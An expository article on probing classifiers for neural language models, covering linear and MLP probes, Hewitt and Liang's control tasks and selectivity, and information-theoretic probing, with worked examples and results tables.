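# Probe expressivity, control tasks and selectivity: does a probe read a network's representation or learn the task itself?

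## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A neural network that processes text turns each word into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new vectors from those of the layer below. The vector that a layer produces for a word is that word's *representation* at that layer. Training, rather than a person, determines what the individual numbers stand for, and they look like noise to a human reader. Probing is one way to find out what they contain. Researchers train a *probe*, a supervised model that is usually small, to predict a known property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the representation alone.

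A probing experiment starts with a trained network. The researcher freezes its weights, runs labelled sentences through it and records the vector that represents each word at some layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the vectors, and measures how often it is right on sentences outside its training data. Researchers have usually concluded from a high score that the network encodes the property at that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method back to work from 2015 on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most common tools for analysing what neural networks represent.

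Belinkov also notes that the score depends on the probe, the probe's labelled data, the network, and the network's training data. The researcher wants to learn about the network, but a different probe or a larger labelled dataset can also change the score.

### Linear and MLP probes

The simplest probe in common use is linear. For a representation *h* it computes

p = softmax(A*h* + b)

where A is a matrix of weights with one row for each possible label, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Each label's score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score.

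An MLP probe (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) puts one or more nonlinear hidden layers in between. The version with one hidden layer, MLP-1, appears in Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, as

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁*h*))

with the constants left out for brevity. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without that step the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix and the probe would be linear again. MLP-2 adds a second hidden layer of the same kind.

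For a representation of 768 numbers and 45 possible labels, a linear probe has about 35,000 weights, while an MLP-1 probe with 1,000 hidden units, a common choice at the time, has about 813,000. The argument depends on *expressivity*, the range of functions that a class of probes can learn, rather than on size. An MLP probe can learn functions that no linear probe can.

### Two tasks and two networks

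Two tasks recur throughout this literature. In part-of-speech tagging the probe has to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. In dependency edge prediction it has to find each word's parent, meaning the word on which it depends grammatically. The sentence "Soon she was running the office", which Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, use as their example of tagging, has these answers:

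| Position | Word | Tag | Position of parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soon | RB (adverb) | 4 |
| 2 | she | PRP (pronoun) | 4 |
| 3 | was | VBD (past-tense verb) | 4 |
| 4 | running | VBG (verb in -ing) | none (root of the sentence) |
| 5 | the | DT (determiner) | 6 |
| 6 | office | NN (singular noun) | 4 |

The labels usually come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles. A dependency edge involves two words, so the probe for that task receives two representations. The counterpart of the linear probe is a *bilinear* probe, which multiplies the two vectors through a single weight matrix to score each pair and picks the candidate parent with the highest score.

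A word's part of speech can often be guessed without context. "The" is nearly always a determiner, though "run" is a verb in "they run daily" and a noun in "a long run". A *word type* is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a *word token* is one occurrence of it in a text. Guessing each type's most frequent part-of-speech tag gets about 90% of tokens right, so probes that beat this baseline can differ in accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points.

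Two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT, recur in later experiments on what a probe's accuracy means. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTM, a kind of network that reads text one word at a time. ELMo learned by predicting the next word from left to right and from right to left. BERT, introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), has 12 or 24 layers and is a Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. It learned by filling in words blanked out of a text.

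Peters and colleagues trained linear probes on their own model, ELMo, and reached 97.3% part-of-speech tagging accuracy on the first layer and 96.8% on the second, close to the 97.3% to 97.8% of dedicated taggers. They argued that a linear classifier adds little capacity of its own, so the score was a direct test of the representation.

### Two bits that differ

A case small enough to work through by hand makes it easier to see how far such an argument holds. Suppose a representation consists of two independent bits, *a* and *b*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the property of interest is whether they differ (their exclusive or, XOR). The four possible cases are equally likely, and the bits differ in two of them, (0,1) and (1,0).

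A linear probe draws a straight line through the plane and predicts "differ" on one side of it. No line works for all four cases, because (0,1) and (1,0) have the same midpoint as (0,0) and (1,1), and that midpoint, (½,½), would have to lie on both sides of the line. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%, for instance by predicting "differ" whenever at least one bit is 1. An MLP probe with two hidden units gets all four right by computing ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

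Whether the representation encodes XOR depends on what "encodes" means. The two bits *a* and *b* determine the answer, but the vector doesn't contain the answer itself, so the MLP probe had to do the comparison. Now take a second network, whose representation holds *a* and a bit *c* that is already the XOR of *a* and *b*. A linear probe scores 100% here by reading off *c*. The MLP probe scores 100% on both networks, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish the network that has computed XOR from the one that has only kept the two bits. The linear probe's accuracy does distinguish them, but its 75% on the first network could mislead someone into thinking that some of the information is missing, when one more layer would be enough to compute XOR.

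Barez and colleagues describe the same difficulty for current models as the difference between a property being *computable from* a representation and being *encoded in* it.

Hewitt and Liang state the general form of the toy case. If a representation is lossless, meaning that the whole sentence could in principle be recovered from it, then a probe that is expressive enough and has enough labelled examples can learn any task from it. The input must determine the answer, as it very nearly does in tagging. An extreme example is a "representation" made up only of the words of the sentence, each written as a number. A large probe trained to tag words from those numbers is a part-of-speech tagger. It may become very accurate, but its accuracy would show nothing about any network, because there was no network. Real representations may or may not be lossless, though for BERT there is a proof, under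 some assumptions, that they are.

The ambiguity matters when someone uses a probe's accuracy as evidence about what the network has learned. It is irrelevant for some other purposes. A safety monitor that flags dangerous behaviour, for example, needs its predictions to be right, whether the network or the probe does the computing. Barez and colleagues describe a language model with a planted backdoor, in which a simple linear detector picks out the triggering inputs almost perfectly.

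### Measuring information in bits

Several of the proposals for resolving the ambiguity rest on three quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a label before one has seen anything else. In bits, it is

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂ (1/p(z))

summed over the possible labels z. A word that is a noun half the time and a verb the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose its representation R contains a single hint about the label, and the hint is right nine times in ten. For someone who sees the hint and trusts it exactly as much as it deserves, the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. This remainder is the *conditional entropy*, H(Z|R). *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty:

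I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A researcher with a real network does not know the true probabilities, so she cannot compute this directly. She can compute the probe's *cross-entropy*, the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Classification probes normally train by minimizing it. A probe that gives 0.9 to the hinted label has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, the best possible. An overconfident probe that gives it 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits, because it gives the correct label only 0.01 in the one case in ten where the hint is wrong. Cross-entropy averaged over the true distribution can never fall below the conditional entropy, so entropy minus cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is 0.53 bits for the first probe and 0.32 for the overconfident one. Belinkov notes that one can view training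 a probe as estimating mutual information in this way.

In the two-bit example, the XOR label has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair (*a*, *b*) determines it, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both answers a probability of one half in every case, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and its estimate of the mutual information is zero. The MLP probe can reduce its cross-entropy to almost zero, which gives the correct estimate of about 1 bit. But the mutual information for the second network, which had computed XOR, is also exactly 1 bit, so this measure doesn't distinguish the two networks.

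### What early probing studies did

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trained a linear probe at each layer of image classifiers to predict the class of the image. By the data processing inequality, a layer that computes its output from the layer below cannot hold more information about the class than the layer below does. Yet the probes did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Since the information cannot have increased, it must have become easier for a linear classifier to use.

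Alain and Bengio use a lion to show why it matters whether information is in a usable form. They present it once as a photograph and once as a hex dump, the file's raw contents printed as characters. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person get away in time. On this view, a linear probe measures the right thing because the classifier's final layer is also linear, and training pushes the whole network towards a form that a linear layer can use. Linear probes are also convenient because fitting them is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, but they warn that very large models can fit random labels and that a probe that did so would give meaningless readings.

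MLP probes spread nevertheless, and by 2019, according to Hewitt and Liang, they were at least as popular as linear ones. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks on sentence vectors, each with 100,000 training sentences, so that they could train classifiers with many parameters in case the vectors encoded a property nonlinearly. The two-bit example shows that this concern is reasonable. Conneau and colleagues also held that if a probe for tense succeeds, the encoder is storing "readable tense information", but an MLP probe's success does not establish this. Some researchers defended MLP probes because the more complex probes ranked representations in much the same order as simple ones. Belinkov calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal and observes that terms such as "quality" and "readability" were often left undefined.

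One safeguard was already in use, the *random-model baseline*: run the same probe on a network whose weights nobody has trained. Zhang and Bowman used it to striking effect. They compared LSTMs trained on language modelling, translation and other objectives with an LSTM that kept its random initial weights, and on each they trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units. They then repeated the comparison with a tenth and a hundredth of the probe's training data. The part-of-speech accuracies, in per cent, were these:

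| Training data for the probe | Most frequent tag for each word type | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 40,000 sentences) | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network scored within about three points of the best trained one. It closed more than half of the gap between the most-frequent-tag baseline and the top score, although it had learned nothing about language. With 1% of the data, it fell below that baseline, while the trained network lost only two points.

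Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recovering the identities of neighbouring words from the untrained network's vectors and memorising which combinations went with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single representation, and these probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The lossless-encoding argument predicts this result, because random weights scramble the sentence but discard little of the information in it. A probe can learn the task from what remains, but only with enough training examples.

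They concluded that the trained networks really had captured syntax, and a score of 94.8% from some 400 sentences is good evidence for that. The size of the effect is much harder to determine. Training the network raised the probe's accuracy by three points or twenty, depending on how much data the probe received, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one amount of data over another. An untrained network also cannot show how much of the 97.0% on the trained network was due to the probe itself. Measuring that requires keeping the trained network and changing the task, which Hewitt and Liang did a year later by training probes to predict random labels.

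## First view: a good probe should fail on random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test of the probe. They keep the trained network, the sentences and the list of possible answers, replace the true labels with random ones, and train the same kind of probe again. The network cannot have learned these labels from its training text, because the researchers generated them at random. If the probe learns them almost as well as it learns parts of speech, its part-of-speech accuracy is weak evidence about what the network encodes.

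Hewitt's 2019 blog post about the same work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the need for such a test with a camera. Training an image classifier on a camera's pictures doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify images.

The post also uses a made-up language to show how a probe can mislead. Linguists have sorted its words into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network represents each word with one of two symbols, M or N, which overlap with the parts of speech but don't distinguish R from S. A probe given only the symbols can't distinguish R from S either, so its errors correctly show what the network lacks. But real representations are long vectors that usually also carry the word's identity. A probe can use this to memorise which words are R and which are S, which raises its accuracy and hides the network's shortcoming. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder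 problem.

### Building a control task

A *control task* has the same inputs and the same set of possible labels as a real task, but it assigns the labels at random. Each word type gets its label from an independent random draw, and every token of that type has the same label.

For part-of-speech tagging, the control task assigns each word type one of the 45 tags at random, with probabilities equal to the tags' frequencies in the real data. Every token then gets the tag of its type, so if C(v) is the tag drawn for word type v, a sentence x₁, …, x_T has the labels C(x₁), …, C(x_T). Drawing from the real distribution keeps common tags common and rare tags rare, although Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution isn't crucial.

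Here is one possible draw for the sentence "Soon she was running the office":

| Word type | Real tag in this sentence | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | RB (adverb) | NN (singular noun) |
| she | PRP (pronoun) | IN (preposition) |
| was | VBD (past-tense verb) | DT (determiner) |
| running | VBG (verb in -ing) | NNP (singular proper noun) |
| the | DT (determiner) | NN (singular noun) |
| office | NN (singular noun) | VBD (past-tense verb) |

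Each word keeps its randomly drawn label throughout the corpus. In "the running of the office", the word "running" is a noun, so its real tag changes from VBG to NN, but its control label is still NNP. To do well on the control task, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and have stored that word's label.

Each word type gets one random label, so a probe that has memorised the labels also gets those words right in sentences it has never seen. If every token had its own random label, the training sentences would not help with new ones, and every probe would score at chance on them. Earlier machine learning research used labels of that kind to show that neural networks can fit pure noise.

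A probe can't memorise labels for words that never occurred in its training data. If a probe trained only on the sentence above is tested on "Soon the office was empty", it can at best label four of the five words from memory and has to guess at "empty". The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word types also occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

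Dependency edges need a different kind of draw. A fixed position such as 14 means nothing as an answer in a sentence of six words. Hewitt and Liang therefore draw one of three behaviours for each word type, with equal probability:

- attach to self: the word's parent is always the word itself
- attach to first: the parent is always the first word of the sentence
- attach to last: the parent is always the last word of the sentence

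One draw for the same sentence gives these answers:

| Position | Word | Real parent | Behaviour drawn | Control parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soon | 4 | attach to last | 6 |
| 2 | she | 4 | attach to self | 2 |
| 3 | was | 4 | attach to first | 1 |
| 4 | running | none (root) | attach to last | 6 |
| 5 | the | 6 | attach to first | 1 |
| 6 | office | 4 | attach to self | 6 |

These edges don't form a grammatical tree, but the real task doesn't require one either. Its evaluation scores each word's predicted parent separately and leaves out the root of the sentence.

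### Selectivity

The measure that Hewitt and Liang build on this is a subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Both accuracies come from the same kind of probe on the same representations, measured on sentences outside the probe's training data. A probe with 97% accuracy on tagging and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 27 points. Negative selectivity means that the probe learned the random labels better than the real ones.

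A probe's success on real labels is more informative if the probe fails on random ones. Most words have one usual tag, so a probe that can recognise words and store an arbitrary label for each can get most of the way to a good tagging score from word identity alone, even if the network's vectors contain nothing that resembles a part of speech.

A probe that is bad at storing arbitrary labels can't easily reach high accuracy by memorizing each word's tag. For example, a linear probe has one row of weights for each tag, and that row must give a high score to every word with the tag. The words randomly assigned the control label NN have nothing in common, so it is hard to find one row that works for all of them. If one row does work for real nouns, the network has given them vectors with something in common. On this argument, high accuracy from a selective probe is evidence about the network,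 because the probe could not easily have done as well on labels that the network's vectors don't encode.

### What the probes did on ELMo

The experiments used the first layer of ELMo and the Penn Treebank, with about 40,000 training sentences. The probes had settings typical of the time, which meant 1,000 hidden units for the MLPs and no regularization. Each probe trained once on the real task and once on the control task. The results, in per cent (selectivity in percentage points), were these:

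| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLP-1 probe scored 97.3% on tagging and the linear probe 97.2%, but the MLP-1 probe was 21.6 points more accurate on random labels. It could have scored high with almost any assignment of tags to words, so its tagging accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

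The linear probe also does more than read the representation. It labelled 71.2% of tokens correctly on a task that has nothing to do with language, and Hewitt and Liang describe linear and bilinear probes as having a significant capacity for memorisation. These probes memorised less than the MLPs, but they could have memorised much less still.

The choice was harder for dependency edges. The MLP-1 probe beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points, which might mean that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's syntactic information. But the MLP-1 probe also learned the random attachments slightly better than the real syntax, so its advantage on the real task could come from ELMo or from its extra capacity, and these two columns aren't enough to tell which.

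### Which limits on the probe work

The obvious remedy is to make the probes weaker. Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to do this, looking for settings that lowered control accuracy without much reducing accuracy on the real task.

The most effective limit for tagging was to make the probe much smaller. An MLP can be given fewer hidden units, and a linear probe can be given a weight matrix of lower rank, so that it reduces the representation to a few numbers before scoring the labels. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP-1 probe still tagged 97.2% of tokens correctly, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Ten hidden units are evidently enough to tell 45 tags apart, while storing unrelated labels for thousands of words seems to need many more.

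| Task | Probe and limit | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | MLP-1, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
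| Dependency edges | MLP-2, 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, worked best for dependency edges. It raised the MLP-1 probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and reduced its accuracy on the real task by 1.8 points. Training on less data improved selectivity on tagging, presumably because a general rule about nouns takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary labels. Later work on description length turned this difference into a measure. For dependency edges, however, training on less data also considerably reduced accuracy on the real task.

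None of these limits worked over a broad range of settings. No one would guess a weight decay of 0.1 in advance, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that finding a selective MLP probe is not trivial. They also chose the settings by hand and report accuracy on the development set, the data researchers normally use to choose settings. The limited probes may therefore look slightly better than they would on fresh data, although that is unlikely to account for a 12-point drop in control accuracy.

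Dropout, the most popular way of regularizing probes, did not reliably make them more selective. It sets a random selection of a model's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. With 40% of them set to zero, selectivity on tagging fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the MLP-1 probe and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the MLP-2 probe, as both became better at the control task. No rate between 20% and 80% consistently produced an accurate and selective MLP for tagging. Early stopping, which ends training before the probe has fully fitted its data, did little for tagging but improved the selectivity of MLPs on dependency edges.

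Hewitt and Liang don't identify why dropout fails, but they note that researchers normally regularize to shrink the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, and that shrinking this gap isn't enough for selectivity. The control task's design suggests why. The label for "office" is the same in every sentence, so a probe that memorises it will also be correct in sentences it has never seen. Memorising word types therefore creates no large gap for dropout to shrink.

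Dropout did help the simpler probes. The linear tagging probe went from 26.0 to 29.8, and the bilinear probe for dependency edges from 6.6 to 16.7, with its accuracy on the real task up from 89.0% to 90.4%. This makes the bilinear probe with dropout considerably more selective than the one with weight decay that Hewitt and Liang picked. (In the running text of their paper 16.7 appears as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe. Their table assigns it to the dropout run, and a separate default run gave 6.7.)

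The MLPs' lead on dependency edges also looks smaller once every probe is limited. The limited MLP-1 probe is half a point less accurate than the limited bilinear one. The MLP-2 probe is still 1.8 points more accurate, but its selectivity is 3.0, against 7.9 for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang take the MLPs' higher accuracy as a sign that a bilinear function cannot reach some of the information about syntactic trees. They may be right, but the evidence is thin because the only probe that keeps the advantage is the least selective of the three.

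### Different probes, different errors

Two probes with nearly the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear and ten MLP-1 probes on tagging with the default settings, added up their errors and inspected the differences by hand.

The MLPs were marginally better than the linear probes on many tags. Their largest gain was on the fine distinction between adjectives and nouns that come before another noun, where they did much better. In "rental equipment", for example, the Penn Treebank annotators marked "rental" as an adjective, but the linear probes labeled it a noun, which would make the phrase a compound of two nouns.

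The linear probes were clearly better at singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labelled these as plural in company names such as Environmental Systems Co. and Cara Operations Co., where a word ends in -s but the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detects separate signals in the vector for "proper noun" and "looks plural" and combines them into "plural proper noun". The linear probe is less able to combine them.

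This resembles the two-bit example. If Hewitt and Liang are right about the company names, the MLP has built a category that ELMo may never have formed, so its prediction is less faithful to ELMo. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. One test would be to remove the plural signal from the vector and check whether the errors disappear. The error counts fit two explanations of the adjective result. The MLP may have built that distinction itself too, or ELMo may encode it in a nonlinear form that the linear probe missed.

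### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Several groups, including Peters and colleagues, had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately on ELMo's first layer than on its second. The natural interpretation is that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained network, an LSTM with random weights that ran on ELMo's context-free word vectors. The control accuracies below are their reported accuracies minus their reported selectivities.

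| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP-1: real | MLP-1: control | MLP-1: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Real-task accuracy alone gives little evidence that ELMo's second layer has learned anything about parts of speech. The second layer's accuracy is lower than the first layer's and at best barely higher than that of a network with random weights. With the MLP probe, it is a tenth of a point lower than the random network's.

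The control columns suggest another explanation. Both kinds of probe learned the random labels most easily on the untrained network, less easily on the first layer and least easily on the second. The control task consists of recognising words and recalling their labels, so word identity must become harder to extract in the same order. Word identity is also a strong clue to part of speech. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that probes on the first layer, which is closer to the input words, do well partly because they can use word identity. Probes on the second layer get less of this help and still reach 96.6%, so they must be using something that the network learned during training.

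This argument works well for the comparison with the untrained network. The linear probe does slightly better on the second layer than on the untrained network, even though the random labels are 10.5 points harder to learn there, and it is hard to see how it could if the layer contained nothing about parts of speech. The comparison between the two trained layers is less conclusive, because control accuracy measures how easily a probe can get at word identity but doesn't show how much the tagging probe used it. Hewitt writes in his own post that the result fits the word-identity explanation but "merely reopens the question".

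The results for dependency edges also give this explanation less support. The bilinear probe scored 89.7% on the first layer and 84.5% on the second, a much larger gap than in tagging, and its selectivity was slightly lower on the second layer (6.2, against 6.7 on the first). Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as consistently more selective across all probes, but this holds only for the MLP-1 probe here, whose selectivity rises from −1.0 to 1.4.

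### The same test on later models

ELMo is old and its architecture is unusual by present standards, so the difference between linear and MLP probes may not hold in newer networks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran word-type control tasks on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). The table below shows their figures for English inflection at the middle of each network.

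| Model | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 97.7 | 55.6 | 98.3 | 41.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97.4 | 41.6 | 97.1 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4 | 48.2 | 97.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 53.8 | 96.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.9 | 58.9 | 95.6 | 64.7 |

The linear probes were generally more selective than the MLPs, and Li and Subramani note that this agrees with the ELMo result. The gaps are smaller than on ELMo, as expected, since their MLP had only 64 hidden units. But the MLP was more selective for inflection on the smaller Qwen model. In Turkish, it was also more selective for several families of models, especially on lexemes. A more expressive probe therefore isn't always less selective, so researchers have to measure selectivity in each case.

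On the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the linear probe with the MLP raised lexeme accuracy from 79.6% to 85.7% but lowered selectivity from 14.6 to 7.9 points. Li and Subramani conclude that some of the MLP's additional success is memorisation. Selectivity for lexemes was low in general, which they read as a sign that surface correlations account for most of the high accuracy in early layers. The low selectivity could also come from the task itself. A word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task is close to a lookup from word type to label and can hardly be much easier than its control, whatever the network has learned.

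### Using selectivity

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They therefore recommend training every probe on both the real task and the control task, and reporting both scores. Among probes that do about equally well on the real task, they recommend the one that does worst on the control task. Linear and bilinear probes are a sensible starting point because they were selective without a search over settings. If a property seems to need an MLP, Hewitt and Liang suggest tuning it for selectivity and starting with far fewer than 1,000 hidden units. When two layers or networks differ in accuracy by a point or less, Hewitt and Liang advise comparing their selectivity before concluding that one represents the property better. The random-model baseline is still useful alongside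 these checks.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. Other researchers have adapted the idea to shortcuts other than word identity. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) draws one random label for each position in a model's written reasoning. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) instead blocks the word-identity shortcut by letting no word type appear in both the training and the test data.

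Barez and colleagues, however, go further than Hewitt and Liang by taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Hewitt and Liang claim that selectivity puts accuracy in context. Low selectivity means that the probe could have memorised its answers from word types, but doesn't show that it did. High selectivity rules out easy memorisation of this kind, but the probe might still work out the property from other information in the vector. Hewitt and Liang set no threshold above which a probe counts as selective. They assume that only the probe can learn random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes.

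Low or negative selectivity also doesn't mean that the network lacks the property. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, applied linear probes to two Pythia language models at 19 points in the models' training. They gave each word type a control label drawn at random from the real label distribution. Selectivity was negative at every point for two properties, the length of a word's dependency edge and its depth in the syntactic tree. The random labels were easier to learn because a linear probe could easily read off a word's identity, while edge length and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence. Yet selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the language models trained.

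## Second view: use the most accurate probe available

Hewitt and Liang advise researchers to prefer a weaker probe when a stronger one can learn random labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, instead advise training the best probe possible, however complex. The two groups disagree about which probe to use because they disagree about what probing measures. People usually describe probing loosely, as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about some property. Pimentel and colleagues take "information" in its technical sense. They want to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the label, and they consider a probe good if it estimates this well.

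### Why every probe underestimates the information

Write T for the label and R for the representation, so that the mutual information is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

A researcher can estimate H(T) by counting how often each label occurs, but H(T|R) depends on p, the true probability of each label given the representation, which nobody knows. A trained probe provides an estimate of p, called q.

The probe's cross-entropy, CE for short, is the average of log₂(1/q) over the true distribution. To see how it relates to H(T|R), split the fraction inside the logarithm:

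1/q = (1/p) × (p/q)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so averaging both sides gives

CE = H(T|R) + D

where D is the average of log₂(p/q). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It can never be negative. The natural logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1. Putting q/p in place of x and averaging over the labels gives at most Σq − Σp, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The average of log(q/p) is therefore at most zero, and the average of log(p/q) is at least zero. Substituting for H(T|R) in the first equation gives

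I(T;R) = H(T) − CE + D ≥ H(T) − CE

The researcher can compute the right-hand side, which is less than the true mutual information by exactly D. For the overconfident probe in the earlier example, D is 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits.

So every probe underestimates the information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy underestimates it least. The formula doesn't include the probe's number of layers or weights. If the aim is to estimate I(T;R), restricting the probe makes the estimate worse.

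The cross-entropy has to be measured on sentences outside the probe's training data. A probe that has only memorised its training sentences does badly on new ones, so the rule already rejects probes that are too large for their data. The rule ranks probes by cross-entropy, so "most accurate" is shorthand for "lowest cross-entropy". The overconfident probe in the example gives the right answer exactly as often as the well-calibrated one, but yields a lower estimate.

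### Learning the task and reading the representation

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. For a probe that receives only R, learning the task means bringing q close to p. If the representation held no information about the label, p would be the same for every r, and no probe of any size could do better on new sentences than guess from the overall label frequencies. Any improvement over such guessing comes from the relationship between R and T.

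The two-bit example shows why this position is appealing. The linear probe's estimate was wrong and the MLP's was right, so someone who distrusted the MLP for being too powerful would have reported the wrong number.

Some researchers adopted the measure. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), for example, also estimates it by subtracting the probe's loss on held-out data from an entropy computed from label frequencies. But in the two-bit example, the measure couldn't distinguish the network that had computed XOR from the one that hadn't. Pimentel and colleagues prove that something very similar happens with real language models.

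### Why BERT has no more information than the sentence

Suppose BERT gives every word in every sentence its own vector. Then a complete, infinitely long table of vectors would be enough to look up the sentence that produced any given vector. This means that BERT, as a function from sentences to vectors, would have an inverse.

The proof needs only this and the data processing inequality, by which computation can't add information. Let S be the sentence.

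- BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)).
- The inverse computes the sentence from the vectors, so I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S).

Both can be true only if the two quantities are equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech, or any other label, as the sentence itself does.

The proof doesn't use anything about how BERT was trained, so it applies equally to ELMo and to a network with random weights, as long as their vectors are all distinct. A researcher who trained better and better probes on BERT would get closer and closer to a number she could have estimated without BERT, by building the best possible tagger for raw text. Pimentel and colleagues themselves write that, under their definition, searching for syntax in such vectors is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance.

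Two years later, some of the same researchers published *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022), in which they used a deep network to estimate how much information the representations hold about the syntax tree of an average English sentence. They report 31.2 bits for each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, because the quantity is in theory the same for every such network and they used their single best estimate for all three. A probe limited to the form of one of the networks' own attention heads extracted at most 28.0 bits from BERT, 25.5 from RoBERTa and 27.7 from ALBERT, and only these figures distinguish the networks. The researchers call the 2020 view the maximum information principle, and grant that probing makes sense only with some constraint on the probe's complexity.

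### Does every sentence get its own vector?

Pimentel and colleagues call their assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences, while the space of vectors is uncountable. If the vectors were independent random draws from a multivariate Gaussian, the chance of drawing the same one twice would be zero.

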